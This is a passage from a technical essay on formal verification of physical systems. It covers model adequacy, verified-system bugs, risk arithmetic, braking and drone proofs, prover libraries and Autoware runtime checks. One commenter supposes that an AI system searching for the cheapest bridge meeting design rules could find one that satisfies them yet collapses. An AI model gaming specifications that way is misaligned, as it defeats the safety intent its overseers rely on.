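Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. The other three bugs were in the verification tools. The worst was in a program that ran IronFleet's verifier and read its output. If the underlying prover crashed, this program reported success, so it would have passed code that asserted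 an obvious falsehood.

For contrast, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, because those systems have far more features and users than research prototypes. The three verified systems and their 16 bugs are also a small sample, and the search concentrated on source code and specifications, so it could have missed faults elsewhere. Still, the proofs seem to have prevented protocol bugs, and the faults seem to have clustered where a proof relied on an assumption about something outside it.

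For software, the remedy can be more proof. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that verified communication code would have prevented about half of the shim bugs, and they found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts. A program's surroundings are mostly other programs, so engineers can keep extending the proof to cover more of them, and better libraries would help.

Physical systems have to work in surroundings that include roads or patients. Fonseca and colleagues could generate every sort of network problem they needed because published standards specify what a network is allowed to do, but no standard lists everything that can happen to a shuttle on a road. Their count of 16 bugs therefore can't be used to estimate how often physical models are wrong. The location of the bugs is more informative, because physical models also depend on assumptions about their surroundings,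 and mistakes in those assumptions are probably harder to find than a failure to account for lost packets.

### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects to the three-part scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues. He says that adding a world model and a specification hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would prefer researchers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen. Like Dickson, he values formal verification and wants it included among safety methods.

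Moving a problem is worthwhile if it becomes easier to solve, as it does for the driverless shuttle. Without a proof, its makers would have to test the controller at many speeds and distances, and repeat the tests after every software update. A proof leaves them mainly having to check that the brakes deliver between 4 and 6 metres per second squared wherever the shuttle runs. Test engineers know how to do that, and the result holds for any later controller certified against the same model.

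DNA synthesis is much less promising. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, of an especially simple kind with about 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

The simulation would also need a starting state. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at that level of detail would produce about 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

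These numbers probably overstate what a proof requires, because a proof need not simulate anything. Omohundro gives the example of a mass on a spring. Its kinetic and potential energy always add up to the same total, *E*. The potential energy is ½*kx*², where *x* is the distance from the resting point and *k* is the spring's stiffness, and it can't exceed *E*. So the mass never moves further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point, however long it swings. But nobody knows of a comparably simple law that limits what a virus can do in a human body, so this kind of proof doesn't help much with Dickson's example.

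A better reply is to prove something easier. A commenter under Dickson's post pointed out that Tegmark and Omohundro had also proposed a machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, a much narrower claim. Omohundro suggested there that synthesis machines should refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a regulator. The proof would then concern cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware, and a committee would judge the biology, as committees already do for work in high-security laboratories. The proof would prevent anyone from bypassing the committee, but safety would still depend on the committee's judgements, which the proof wouldn't make any more reliable.

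Dickson raises a further difficulty that better science wouldn't remove. Even if a synthesis machine comes with a correct proof, the buyer still has to know that the machine matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden back door. Checking that could mean taking it apart. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't check whether the system that answers is the one the proof describes. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspections. These would be part of validation, but engineers would have to inspect each machine and keep doing so after they had accepted the general model.

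Hatfield-Dodds also argues that modern neural networks, with billions of parameters, are far too large for verification tools to analyse. Neither a larger library of formal mathematics nor a better-tested model of the physical world would solve that problem. Omohundro proposes that, instead of verifying the network, we require the AI system to produce a simple program or control rule, with a proof, before it is allowed to act in a dangerous setting. The system itself could then be as complicated as its makers liked. This makes the proof more manageable, but the simple program still needs a model of the place where it will act.

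### Whether engineers can derive their models from physics

Omohundro claimed that known physical laws already cover everyday matter. In response, commenters on Dickson's post argued at length about whether engineers could derive their models from those laws.

One commenter doubted that this was possible. People simplify optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors in different ways, and each simplification depends on measurements of the thing being modelled. Engineers often don't know how one level of description connects to the next, so they build in large margins to absorb the effects they can't model. The commenter imagined giving a well-educated person quantum field theory, the basic theory of particles and forces, and asking how water freezes under high pressure. Without having seen the experiments, that person would have no idea that unusual forms of ice appear. The commenter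 expected this gap to be "the death of anything like formal verification".

Another commenter, who had worked on molecular simulation, thought this was too pessimistic about the physics. Physicists know how quantum field theory simplifies to ordinary quantum mechanics and chemistry, and how those lead to the mechanics of fluids and solids. Each step loses some accuracy, but physicists know what they are leaving out. For example, nobody includes the gravity between water molecules when calculating water's freezing point, because it is far too weak to matter.

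The second commenter offered some evidence that researchers do not adjust such calculations until they match experiments, which the sceptic might suspect them of doing. For decades, density functional theory, a standard method for computing the properties of materials, underestimated the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current in a semiconductor. Everybody in the field knew the right values, so researchers who were fudging their results would have removed the error.

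This is good evidence of honesty but less reassuring for a safety proof. A verifier needs a limit on how far the model can be from reality, and knowing that the answer usually comes out too small doesn't provide one. The second commenter claimed only that known physics would give the right freezing point on an impossibly powerful computer, and probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification. So the two disagreed less than it first appeared, and neither thought engineers could soon derive a complete safety model from fundamental laws.

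Omohundro also accepts that engineers need data. He says that the formulas and tables in a mechanical engineering handbook come from "inference from fundamental physics and experimental tests", and that better physics means fewer experiments. He concedes that two steps between quantum physics and everyday matter have no general formal justification yet. One leads from the quantum equations to the probabilities of measurements, and the other from the motion of individual particles to the statistical behaviour of a gas. He would add both to the formal library as axioms because experiments support them. So even on the view most favourable to formal libraries, some of their contents must come from experiments.

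Omohundro notes that experiments alone can also support a guarantee if test conditions have the same distribution as conditions in use. This is difficult to ensure outdoors. Suppose the shuttle's engineers measure its braking on 500 days, none of them icy, and every measurement falls between 4 and 6 metres per second squared. The data fit a model in which braking always stays in that range and a model in which it drops to 1 on ice equally well. Only a test on ice would distinguish the two, and someone would have to think of running it. A laboratory can shut out most outside influences, but a road or a river is open to influences that nobody has listed, so agreement with past data can support a model of it without showing that the model is complete.

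Engineers also have to choose how much detail to include in a model. In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and Omohundro cited this as an accident that provable engineering might prevent. A commenter asked how anyone would prove that a ship won't lose power. The proof is hopeless if the model is at the level of basic physics, but trivial if it is a circuit diagram, because the power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro agreed that engineers can't prevent all physical failures, but said they can limit the probability of failures and the damage they do. Any such limit would depend on how often real generators break down, which engineers can learn only from records of real generators.

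Checking a model against reality is even harder when someone is looking for its mistakes. Chip designers use a model of the digital logic, which depends on a model of the physical layout, which in turn depends on the physics of the materials. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip, and the attacker can use this to steal cryptographic keys. Proofs about the digital logic remain correct, but the chip no longer behaves as the digital model describes.

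Omohundro concludes that engineers need a formal model of the electrical interference between memory cells, from which they could prove which access patterns are safe. This supports more formalisation, but somebody had to notice the interference before anyone could formalise it.

A commenter made a similar point about bridges. Design rules work partly because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still fails. An AI system that searched widely for the cheapest bridge meeting the rules could end up with such a design without intending harm.

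### What a better proof is worth

It is possible to put this disagreement into numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were writing about reports that give very low probabilities for disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

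P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The risk of disaster from a flawed argument alone is then one in a million, a thousand times the risk given in the report.

Ord and colleagues divide *A* into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's laws are adequate for most bridges but not for electrons in atoms.

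A proof assistant deals with the calculations, which is a real gain. Ord and colleagues think an error rate of one in a thousand for a simple calculation is not unreasonable, partly because studies of hospitals find dosing errors in 1% to 2% of cases. One safety analysis for an American particle accelerator took around 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had even a one in ten thousand chance of a calculation or modelling error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated limit.

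Some famous predictions failed because the model or theory was wrong, and a machine-checked proof would only have confirmed the wrong answer. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory itself was inadequate, because radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, was unknown at the time.

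When a system has a finished proof, the calculations are almost certainly right, so *A* depends on whether the model and the theory behind it are adequate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they aren't, and a 10% chance of harm in that case. The table shows the total risk with and without a proof. The "no proof" rows assume that an unproved design would cause harm 5% of the time even if the model were adequate.

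| Situation | Risk if the model is adequate | Chance that the model is inadequate | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0505 |
| No proof, better-checked model | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0503 |
| First proof | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.001001 |
| Proof with a bound a thousand times lower | 0.000000001 | 0.01 | 0.001000 |
| First proof, better-checked model | 0.000001 | 0.005 | 0.000501 |

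The critics' case, in its simplest form, is that once there is a proof, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the model. Making the proved bound a thousand times lower reduces the total risk by about 0.1%, while halving the chance that the model is inadequate reduces it by about half. Looser models and runtime monitors are both attempts to reduce the risk from the model.

The inputs are guesses, though the 1% chance that an argument fails has some support. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. They admit that nobody has much idea how likely harm is when an argument fails. The conclusion still holds if both numbers change a lot, as long as their product is much larger than the proved bound.

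A flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean the risk is higher than estimated, either. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that its safety case relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be around to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original figure.

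Ord and colleagues recommend backing up one argument with others that don't depend on it. Two independent safety models, each with a 1% chance of being inadequate, would both be inadequate only once in 10,000 cases. In the example above, that would reduce the total risk to roughly 0.00001. Real models are rarely so independent, because people with the same training tend to leave out the same things. A second team at Castle Bravo could easily have neglected lithium-7 too.

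The first two rows of the table give a reason to favour libraries instead. Without a proof, halving the chance of an inadequate model barely changes the total risk. The first proof cuts that risk about fiftyfold, from 0.05 to 0.001. If missing mathematics prevents that proof, library coverage is the binding constraint until somebody fills the gap, and validation is afterwards. So coverage can limit what can be assured, even where it has almost no effect on how strong the existing proofs are.

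The strength of this reply depends on the 5%, and engineers without a proof can often do better than that by running the model on a computer. If 3,000 independent random runs all end safely, standard statistics gives 95% confidence that the risk within the model is below about 0.001. The total risk is then at most about 0.002, and a proof would only halve it. Simulation doesn't need a formal library, so for many ordinary machines it could provide most of the benefit while the library is still incomplete.

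Random runs are much less useful against an attacker, who will look for the one case in a billion that the runs missed. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a flaw in an unproved design, and is certain to cause harm if the model is inadequate. The total risk without a proof is about 0.5, and a proof reduces it to 0.01. That reduction is bigger than it was without an attacker, but the remaining risk is ten times as high, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

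## The mathematics that physical safety proofs use: two worked examples

Whether missing mathematics limits a safety proof depends on which mathematics the proof uses. Little more than school calculus is needed to prove that a vehicle stops before an obstacle, but the most natural model of a drone staying in its corridor in gusty air requires a theory that no proof assistant is known to have contained before 2026. For both proofs, one can list the mathematics required, check whether proof assistants' libraries contain it, and then change an assumption to see how much of the guarantee still holds.

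### A vehicle braking before an obstacle

A vehicle is travelling at speed *v* when its sensors detect an obstacle ahead. It continues at that speed for up to τ seconds while the computer responds and the brakes engage. It then decelerates at a rate of at least *B* metres per second squared until it stops. The engineer wants to know how far away the obstacle must be when detected for the vehicle to stop before reaching it.

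During the reaction time the vehicle covers at most *v*τ. If it then slowed at exactly *B*, it would need another *v*²/(2*B*), as the shuttle did. Real brakes don't slow a vehicle at a constant rate, so a useful proof has to cover every deceleration of *B* or more, including one that varies. Let *x* be the distance travelled since the brakes engaged and *u* the current speed, and consider the quantity

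*x* + *u*²/(2*B*).

The first term rises at rate *u*, because speed is the rate at which distance grows. The second term falls at a rate of at least *u*, because the vehicle is losing at least *B* of speed every second. The sum therefore never increases. It starts at *v*²/(2*B*), and when the vehicle stops it equals *x*, so *x* can't exceed *v*²/(2*B*). The safe distance is

*v*τ + *v*²/(2*B*).

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and *B* = 6, this gives 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres. It has 33.3 metres left when the brakes engage, so it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 33.3), or about 11.5 metres per second (over 40 km/h), even though every step of the proof is correct.

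The reaction time matters almost as much. If it is one second rather than half a second, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second on a dry road.

The proof uses derivatives, some algebra, and the fact that a quantity whose derivative is never positive can't increase, all of which are in Mathlib. Mathlib also has much of the general theory of differential equations, for an engineer who wants to state the model that way. *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean* (Yin and Kudryashov, 2026) formalises the standard theorem that such equations have exactly one solution over a short enough time. The formalisation is about 2,500 lines long, parts of which are now in Mathlib. This proof doesn't need solutions that last for all future time, the gap that stopped Doll and Shames, because the vehicle stops within a few seconds.

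So a larger library would add nothing to this certificate. Someone would still have to find out whether the brakes and the road allow a deceleration of 6.

The engineer can also make a weaker assumption. Setting *B* = 4 makes the safe distance 60 metres on every road, wet or dry. Covering ice as well requires *B* = 1 and a distance of 210 metres, which would make driving in a city nearly impossible. Somebody has to use knowledge of roads to decide which ones the vehicle may use.

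### A drone in gusty air

The second example involves chance. A drone flies along a corridor, and *X* is its sideways distance from the centre line in metres. A controller pushes it back towards the centre while gusts knock it about. A common way to model this is the equation

d*X* = −*kX* d*t* + σ d*W*, with *X* = 0 at the start.

The first term represents the controller, which pulls harder the further the drone has strayed. The second represents the wind. *W* is Brownian motion, a continuous but constantly jittering random path. Over any period of *t* seconds, it changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance *t*, independently of everything before. The number σ sets the strength of the gusts. It is measured in metres per square root of a second because the typical drift grows with the square root of time.

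The safety specification is that the drone should stay within *c* metres of the centre line for *T* seconds. To bound the probability of failure, the engineer tracks *X*², the square of the drone's distance from the line.

In ordinary calculus, *X*² changes at 2*X* times the rate at which *X* changes. Brownian motion adds a term. In a short time *h* a gust moves the drone by roughly σ√*h* to one side or the other, and the square of that, roughly σ²*h*, is positive whichever way the gust blew. These squares accumulate instead of cancelling out. Itô's formula makes this exact:

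d(*X*²) = (σ² − 2*kX*²) d*t* + 2σ*X* d*W*.

The last term averages to zero, since the next gust is as likely to push one way as the other. The term −2*kX*² comes from the controller and is never positive. So *X*² grows by at most σ² per second on average.

Now stop the clock when the drone reaches the edge of the corridor, or at time *T* if it never does. The average of *X*² at that moment is at most σ²*T*. Let *p* be the probability that the drone reached the edge. In those flights *X*² equals *c*², and in all the others it is at least zero, so the average is at least *pc*². Therefore *pc*² ≤ σ²*T*, which gives

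*p* ≤ σ²*T*/*c*².

With σ = 0.1, a flight of 100 seconds and a corridor 5 metres wide on each side, the bound is 0.04. Doubling σ raises it to 0.16.

The bound is very loose. In this model, even a drone whose controller had failed (*k* = 0) would leave the corridor only about once in a million flights, and a drone with a working controller would do so less often. Doubling σ raises the probability for the failed controller to about 2.5%, roughly 20,000 times higher, while the bound rises only fourfold. An engineer who relied on the model's true probability would therefore need to know σ very accurately.

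### What the libraries had, and when

Writing the drone's equation in Lean requires Brownian motion, which *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2025) constructed only at the end of 2025. The derivation also needs Itô's formula, applied to the square of a process that includes a controller.

That was not yet possible in June 2026. The formula that Coelho published that month required bounded derivatives. It therefore excluded *x*², the function that the drone proof uses, because its derivative, 2*x*, is unbounded. The formula also applied only to functions of Brownian motion itself, and *X* is Brownian motion plus the pull of a controller.

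By November both restrictions were gone. Coelho (2026), in *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4*, presents a version for any function with continuous second derivatives and processes that combine a drift with Brownian noise. This library is separate from Mathlib and is for pricing financial contracts, but economists also use the equation for a drone in the wind to model interest rates.

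A smaller gap remains. The library proves that equations like the drone's have a unique solution over any period, but over long periods it doesn't connect that solution to a continuous path. Whether the drone ever touches the edge depends on its whole path. The library does supply paths over short periods, but for a controller with *k* = 0.5 per second, its condition allows less than 2 seconds of flight. Working with *Z* = *X* − σ*W* avoids this limit because the noise drops out. For each possible path of the wind, *Z* then obeys an ordinary differential equation that the older theory can solve. The results needed for a complete proof therefore seem to exist, though somebody would still have to combine them.

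The same shortage affected StochBench, which Coelho describes as a collection of 450 graduate-level problems about random processes in Lean. Tools such as the Itô integral were unavailable, so 336 of the problems include the required properties as hypotheses. A safety proof could also assume the properties it needs, but Lean wouldn't have checked them.

### The same bound with simpler mathematics

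An engineer who wanted this guarantee in June 2026 could have had it by changing the model. Instead of following the drone continuously, suppose that the model gives its position every *h* seconds:

*X*ₙ₊₁ = *aX*ₙ + *G*ₙ₊₁.

Here *a* = 1 − *kh* is the fraction of the deviation that remains after the controller acts for one step, and *G* is the displacement the wind causes during that step. Whatever happened in earlier steps, *G* averages zero and *G*² averages at most σ²*h*.

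Squaring the equation gives

*X*ₙ₊₁² = *a*²*X*ₙ² + 2*aX*ₙ*G*ₙ₊₁ + *G*ₙ₊₁².

The middle term averages to zero. If *a* lies between −1 and 1, the first term is at most *X*ₙ², so the average of *X*² rises by at most σ²*h* per step. If we stop counting once the drone is *c* metres or more from the centre, the average after *T*/*h* steps is at most σ²*T*. The rest of the argument is the same as before and gives the same bound, σ²*T*/*c*².

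This proof needs conditional expectations (averages given past events) and finite sums. Mathlib already has conditional expectation, along with a theory of martingales (fair-game processes) that covers similar arguments. If each gust takes one of finitely many values, ordinary sums of fractions are enough. The proof doesn't use Brownian motion or the normal distribution.

The discrete model doesn't describe what happens between steps, so the drone could leave the corridor and return unnoticed. One remedy is to assume a top sideways speed. At 2 metres per second and with steps of 0.1 seconds, a drone that is inside at both ends of a step can stray at most 0.1 metres outside in between. Proving the bound for 4.9 metres instead of 5 covers this, and raises the bound from 4% to about 4.2%. But the speed limit is a new assumption, which someone has to check. Brownian motion has no such limit,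 so on this point the discrete model may be closer to a real drone.

The step also has to be short enough for the controller to work. With *k* = 0.5 per second and steps of 5 seconds, *a* is −1.5, and each correction overshoots so far that the deviation grows.

Finally, the engineer loses the proved connection to the continuous model. Sampling the continuous model every *h* seconds does give an equation of this form, with slightly different constants, but proving this requires the stochastic calculus that the engineer was trying to avoid. The loss may matter less than it seems, because a flight recorder also stores positions at fixed intervals, so the engineer can compare the discrete model with the data directly.

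Simpler mathematics doesn't guarantee that the formal statement means what its author intended. Coelho ran into this problem with a model that divides a period *T* into *n* steps. A theorem about what happens as *n* grows assumed a certain condition for every *n*, including zero. Lean defines *T*/0 as 0, so when *n* is zero the steps have length zero and the condition fails. The hypothesis was therefore impossible to satisfy, so the theorem applied to no market. Lean accepted the theorem, and it passed the automatic audits. Somebody found the flaw by reading the statement. A careless version of the drone theorem could fail in the same way, since it also divides a flight into steps.

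### When the gusts don't fit the model

Both drone proofs depend on claims about the wind. Meteorologists might object that very strong gusts are more common than the normal distribution predicts, and that gusts persist for a while.

The bound can hold even when the gusts have heavy tails, because it depends only on the average squared gust. Suppose the air is still except in one step out of 25,000, when a gust throws the drone 5 metres to the left or right. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the average squared gust is 25/25,000 = 0.001 square metres, which equals σ²*h* for σ = 0.1. A flight of 100 seconds has 1,000 steps, so the chance of meeting such a gust and leaving the corridor is about 3.9%. The 4% bound still holds and is almost exact, so no proof could improve it much without assuming more about the gusts.

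An engineer who assumes normally distributed gusts can prove a much smaller bound, 2 exp(−*c*²/(2σ²*T*)), which is about 7 in a million here. With the rare violent gusts, the actual probability would be about 5,000 times that bound. A proof that gives a smaller bound can therefore be less reliable, because it depends on a stronger assumption about the gusts.

Heavy tails also make σ hard to measure. Someone who logged 1,000 seconds of flight in this air would have a 67% chance of recording no gusts, in which case they would estimate σ as zero. For some distributions with even heavier tails, the average squared gust is infinite, so no value of σ makes the theorem apply.

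Persistent gusts weaken the guarantee more. The derivation dropped the term 2*aX*ₙ*G*ₙ₊₁ because the next gust averaged zero whatever had happened before. If a gust that has been pushing the drone to the left will probably keep doing so, that term is positive on average. If each gust lasts 2 seconds, or 20 steps, its 20 equal pushes move the drone 20 times as far as one push, whereas 20 independent pushes typically move it only about 4.5 times as far. The variance that builds up over the flight is then 20 times larger, and the valid bound is 0.8 instead of 0.04. With normally distributed gusts and the controller switched off, the drone would leave the corridor in roughly 45% of flights. An engineer who measured only the size of the push in each step would not detect the persistence.

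A steady crosswind is the extreme case. If it moves the drone at 1 metre per second and *k* is 0.1 per second, the drone always crosses the 5-metre line after about 7 seconds.

Better validation can create a need for more mathematics. Once somebody has noticed the persistence in the wind, the engineer can account for it by making the wind a second changing quantity in the model, with its own equation. The continuous version then needs Itô's formula for two variables, and Coelho has only the product rule in full. The general two-variable formula is one of 20 entries in the library that prove less than their names suggest. The product rule would probably be enough for an argument about squares, but a more elaborate argument could need the general formula.

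| Example | Mathematics in the proof | Coverage in November 2026 | Assumption that carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking vehicle | Derivatives and inequalities | Mathlib | The brakes deliver at least *B* within τ seconds |
| Drone, continuous time | Brownian motion, Itô's formula, stopping at a random time | Mostly Coelho's library, outside Mathlib | σ is right and gusts don't persist |
| Drone, discrete time | Conditional averages, finite sums | Mathlib | σ is right, gusts don't persist, and the drone moves little between steps |

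Missing library mathematics was the main obstacle for only one of these three proofs. The gap lasted until well into 2026, but an engineer willing to work in discrete time could have avoided it. All three guarantees can become worthless if a number or an assumption about the surroundings is wrong. Two simple examples can't show whether the same holds for power grids or for machines made of soft or flowing materials, where a simpler model may not be available. They do suggest checking whether a claim needs the missing theory before concluding that the library is the obstacle.

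### Provers built for physical systems

Engineers have proved things about vehicles and robots for years without Mathlib. One of the main tools is KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for *hybrid systems*, in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments and a machine moves continuously in between. Its language, differential dynamic logic, describes these systems as short programs that can contain differential equations. A program can leave a choice open, for example by allowing an obstacle to move at any speed up to a maximum, and a safety proof then has to cover every choice.

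Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a toy car that must keep its position *p* above zero. The controller sets the velocity *v* directly and chooses again at least every *T* seconds. It may pick any *v* for which *p* + *Tv* is positive. If *v* is negative, the car can get no lower than *p* + *Tv* before the next choice. Otherwise, it gets no closer to zero. Since *p* is still positive at the next choice, the same argument applies again, however long the journey lasts. The proof covers every controller that obeys the rule, including a neural network.

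KeYmaera X needs only a small library because its logic includes rules for differential equations. One rule lets the user prove that a condition stays true by checking its rate of change, without solving the equation. The braking proof applied this rule to *x* + *u*²/(2*B*).

The rule would also work for the drone if the random gusts were replaced by a wind that could vary in any way but never pushed the drone faster than 2 metres per second. With *k* = 0.5, the controller's pull matches the strongest wind when the drone is 4 metres out, so the drone never gets further than that. The guarantee has no time limit, and it holds however long the gusts last. But a lasting push of 3 metres per second would carry the drone out of the corridor in under 4 seconds.

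### A published case: robots that avoid obstacles

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses KeYmaera, an earlier version of the tool, to prove that a wheeled robot avoids collisions. The robot drives along curves on a flat floor and chooses safe speeds using a well-known method.

They assume that the robot can always brake at rate *b* or harder, never accelerates faster than *A*, and reconsiders its choice at least every ε seconds. For stationary obstacles, they proved that the robot may accelerate only if the distance to the nearest one exceeds

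*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*).

The formula allows for the worst case, in which the robot accelerates for ε seconds before it can react. In that time it covers *A*ε²/2 + ε*v*, and it then has to brake from a higher speed, which accounts for the factor *A*/*b*. If *A* is zero, the formula becomes ε*v* + *v*²/(2*b*), the safe distance for the braking vehicle. All the quantities are symbols, so one proof covers robots with any brakes. A robot moving at 1 metre per second, with *A* and *b* both 1 and a delay of 0.05 seconds, needs about 0.6 metres of clearance.

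Moving obstacles make it harder to say what "safe" means, since no robot can stop somebody from running into it. Mitsch and colleagues first prove passive safety, meaning that if there is a collision, the robot was standing still. They assume only that the obstacles have a maximum speed *V*. A robot could satisfy this property by stopping right in front of a moving vehicle, so they also prove a stronger one: the robot leaves the obstacle enough room to brake. This requires further assumptions about the obstacle's brakes and reaction time. For the robot above and an obstacle moving at 1 metre per second, passive safety requires a distance of about 1.7 metres. The stronger property requires about 2.7 metres if the obstacle has the same brakes as the robot and reacts in half a second.

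The paper's list of example distances for moving obstacles gives 0.61 metres for the passive case, not 1.7. This looks like a copying error, because all five distances match those in the list for stationary obstacles. In the paper's separate list of maximum speeds, three of the ten entries disagree with the formula. KeYmaera checked the formula, but no prover checked the lists. An engineer who relied on the 0.61 metres would have given the robot about a third of the room it needed.

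Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs can't show whether the model is realistic, and they propose monitors that compare the model with the robot's behaviour during operation.

### Isabelle, and the cost of arithmetic

The general-purpose proof assistant Isabelle also has a longer record than Lean in this area. According to Yin and Kudryashov, its libraries cover the existence of solutions, how solutions depend on their starting point, and a theorem about the long-run behaviour of systems with two variables. They also include a verified numerical method for approximating solutions, whereas Yin and Kudryashov's own work for Lean has no computational part. Computation matters because most equations that engineers meet can't be solved with a neat formula.

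Mitsch and colleagues mention a project that used Isabelle to prove that a robot's C program correctly implements the same speed-choosing method. That project's argument about how the robot then moves was only on paper, so their work and the Isabelle proof complement each other. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2024) brings the logic of KeYmaera X into PVS, another general-purpose prover.

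Even with a good logic and enough theory, a prover can be too slow. In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) looked at programs that compute where a system could be at each moment, given a range of starting points. These programs are fast and complicated, and few have been formally verified, so Qian and Platzer check the answers instead of the programs.

One of their examples is the equation *x*′ = *x*², where *x* starts at a value *z* between 1 and 1.25 and runs for an eighth of a second. A program proposes that *x* stays within 0.125 of *z* + *z*²*t*. The check is to substitute any curve within that margin into the right-hand side of the equation and integrate from *z*. The result differs from *z* + *z*²*t* by less than 0.083. Every curve inside the margin therefore leads to another curve well inside it, so the true solution is inside too.

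The usual justification for that last step is Schauder's fixed-point theorem, one of the results that Yin, Taylor and colleagues found missing from Mathlib when they formalised quantum computing. Qian and Platzer show that this gap is avoidable too, because the logic of KeYmaera X can use a much more basic rule instead. To prove that a system stays inside a boundary, one may assume that it hasn't yet crossed the boundary and show that the system then can't touch it.

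Qian and Platzer collected 17 results from three programs, on problems from an annual competition. Their checker accepted all 8 results from one program, Ariadne, and rejected all 9 from the other two. A rejection means the evidence was faulty, but the bounds could still be right. When Qian and Platzer followed up the rejections, however, they found errors in both programs that produced wrong bounds on other problems.

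The checker has two versions, one in KeYmaera X and one in Lean. In KeYmaera X, checking the first 10 steps of one result took 459 seconds, mainly because the tool uses general-purpose algebra software for its arithmetic. The Lean version checked all 10,001 steps in 103 seconds. It was this fast because it ran compiled code, so its users have to trust more than Lean's small kernel. The obstacle in KeYmaera X was slow arithmetic, which neither a larger library nor a better-tested model would have fixed.

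### How often the assumptions hold

Two recent car projects compared proved models with something outside the prover. Prebet and colleagues worked on a highway problem that came with a written specification and a simulator for training neural networks. They proved that a car on a single straight lane never collides, given a guaranteed minimum braking rate and a maximum reaction time. They then found that the simulator didn't match the specification and tried to repair the mismatch. After training two networks in the simulator, they found many situations in which the networks would act unsafely.

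Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied Autoware, open-source driving software that runs on real vehicles. A model that followed the software closely contained trigonometric functions, which made proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. Ishii replaced it with a simpler model that describes the next target point as seen from the vehicle, and proved that the vehicle stays close to its planned path. The model assumes that the vehicle never accelerates or brakes at more than 1.5 metres per second squared and that the controller acts at least once every 0.03 seconds. It also restricts how sharply the vehicle may turn and how fast it may go at a given distance from the target.

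Ishii then ran the software on 163 routes through a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and split the recordings into short stretches, each ending at a target point. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the vehicle met all the model's assumptions in 84% of stretches in a basic simulator, and in 77% in a more detailed one. In every one of those stretches it reached its target, as the proof implies it can. In the others, it broke an assumption at the start or along the way, sometimes with accelerations of up to 2.5 metres per second squared, and it often missed the target.

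The proof therefore did not apply to roughly one stretch in six in the basic simulator and nearly one in four in the more realistic one. Loosening the tolerance to 0.8 metres raised the share of stretches that met the assumptions only slightly, to 85% and 81%. These figures exclude the routes on which the software failed to produce a recording, 7 in the basic simulator and 19 in the other. Both simulators are themselves models, so the assumptions could hold more or less often for a car on a real street in Shinjuku.

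## What cheaper formalisation has and has not changed

The proofs about highway driving and Autoware used KeYmaera X, which needs little library mathematics, so they can't show how much a larger library would help with proofs of physical safety. The events of 2026 are better evidence, because AI systems made formalisation far cheaper that year. If missing library mathematics had been the main obstacle, the growth of the libraries should have led to new guarantees about machines, power grids and other physical systems.

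### How much formal mathematics appeared

Formal proofs used to be slow to write. Cook (2026) says in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, and Krippendorf and colleagues recall that a one-line step on paper could take a day in Lean.

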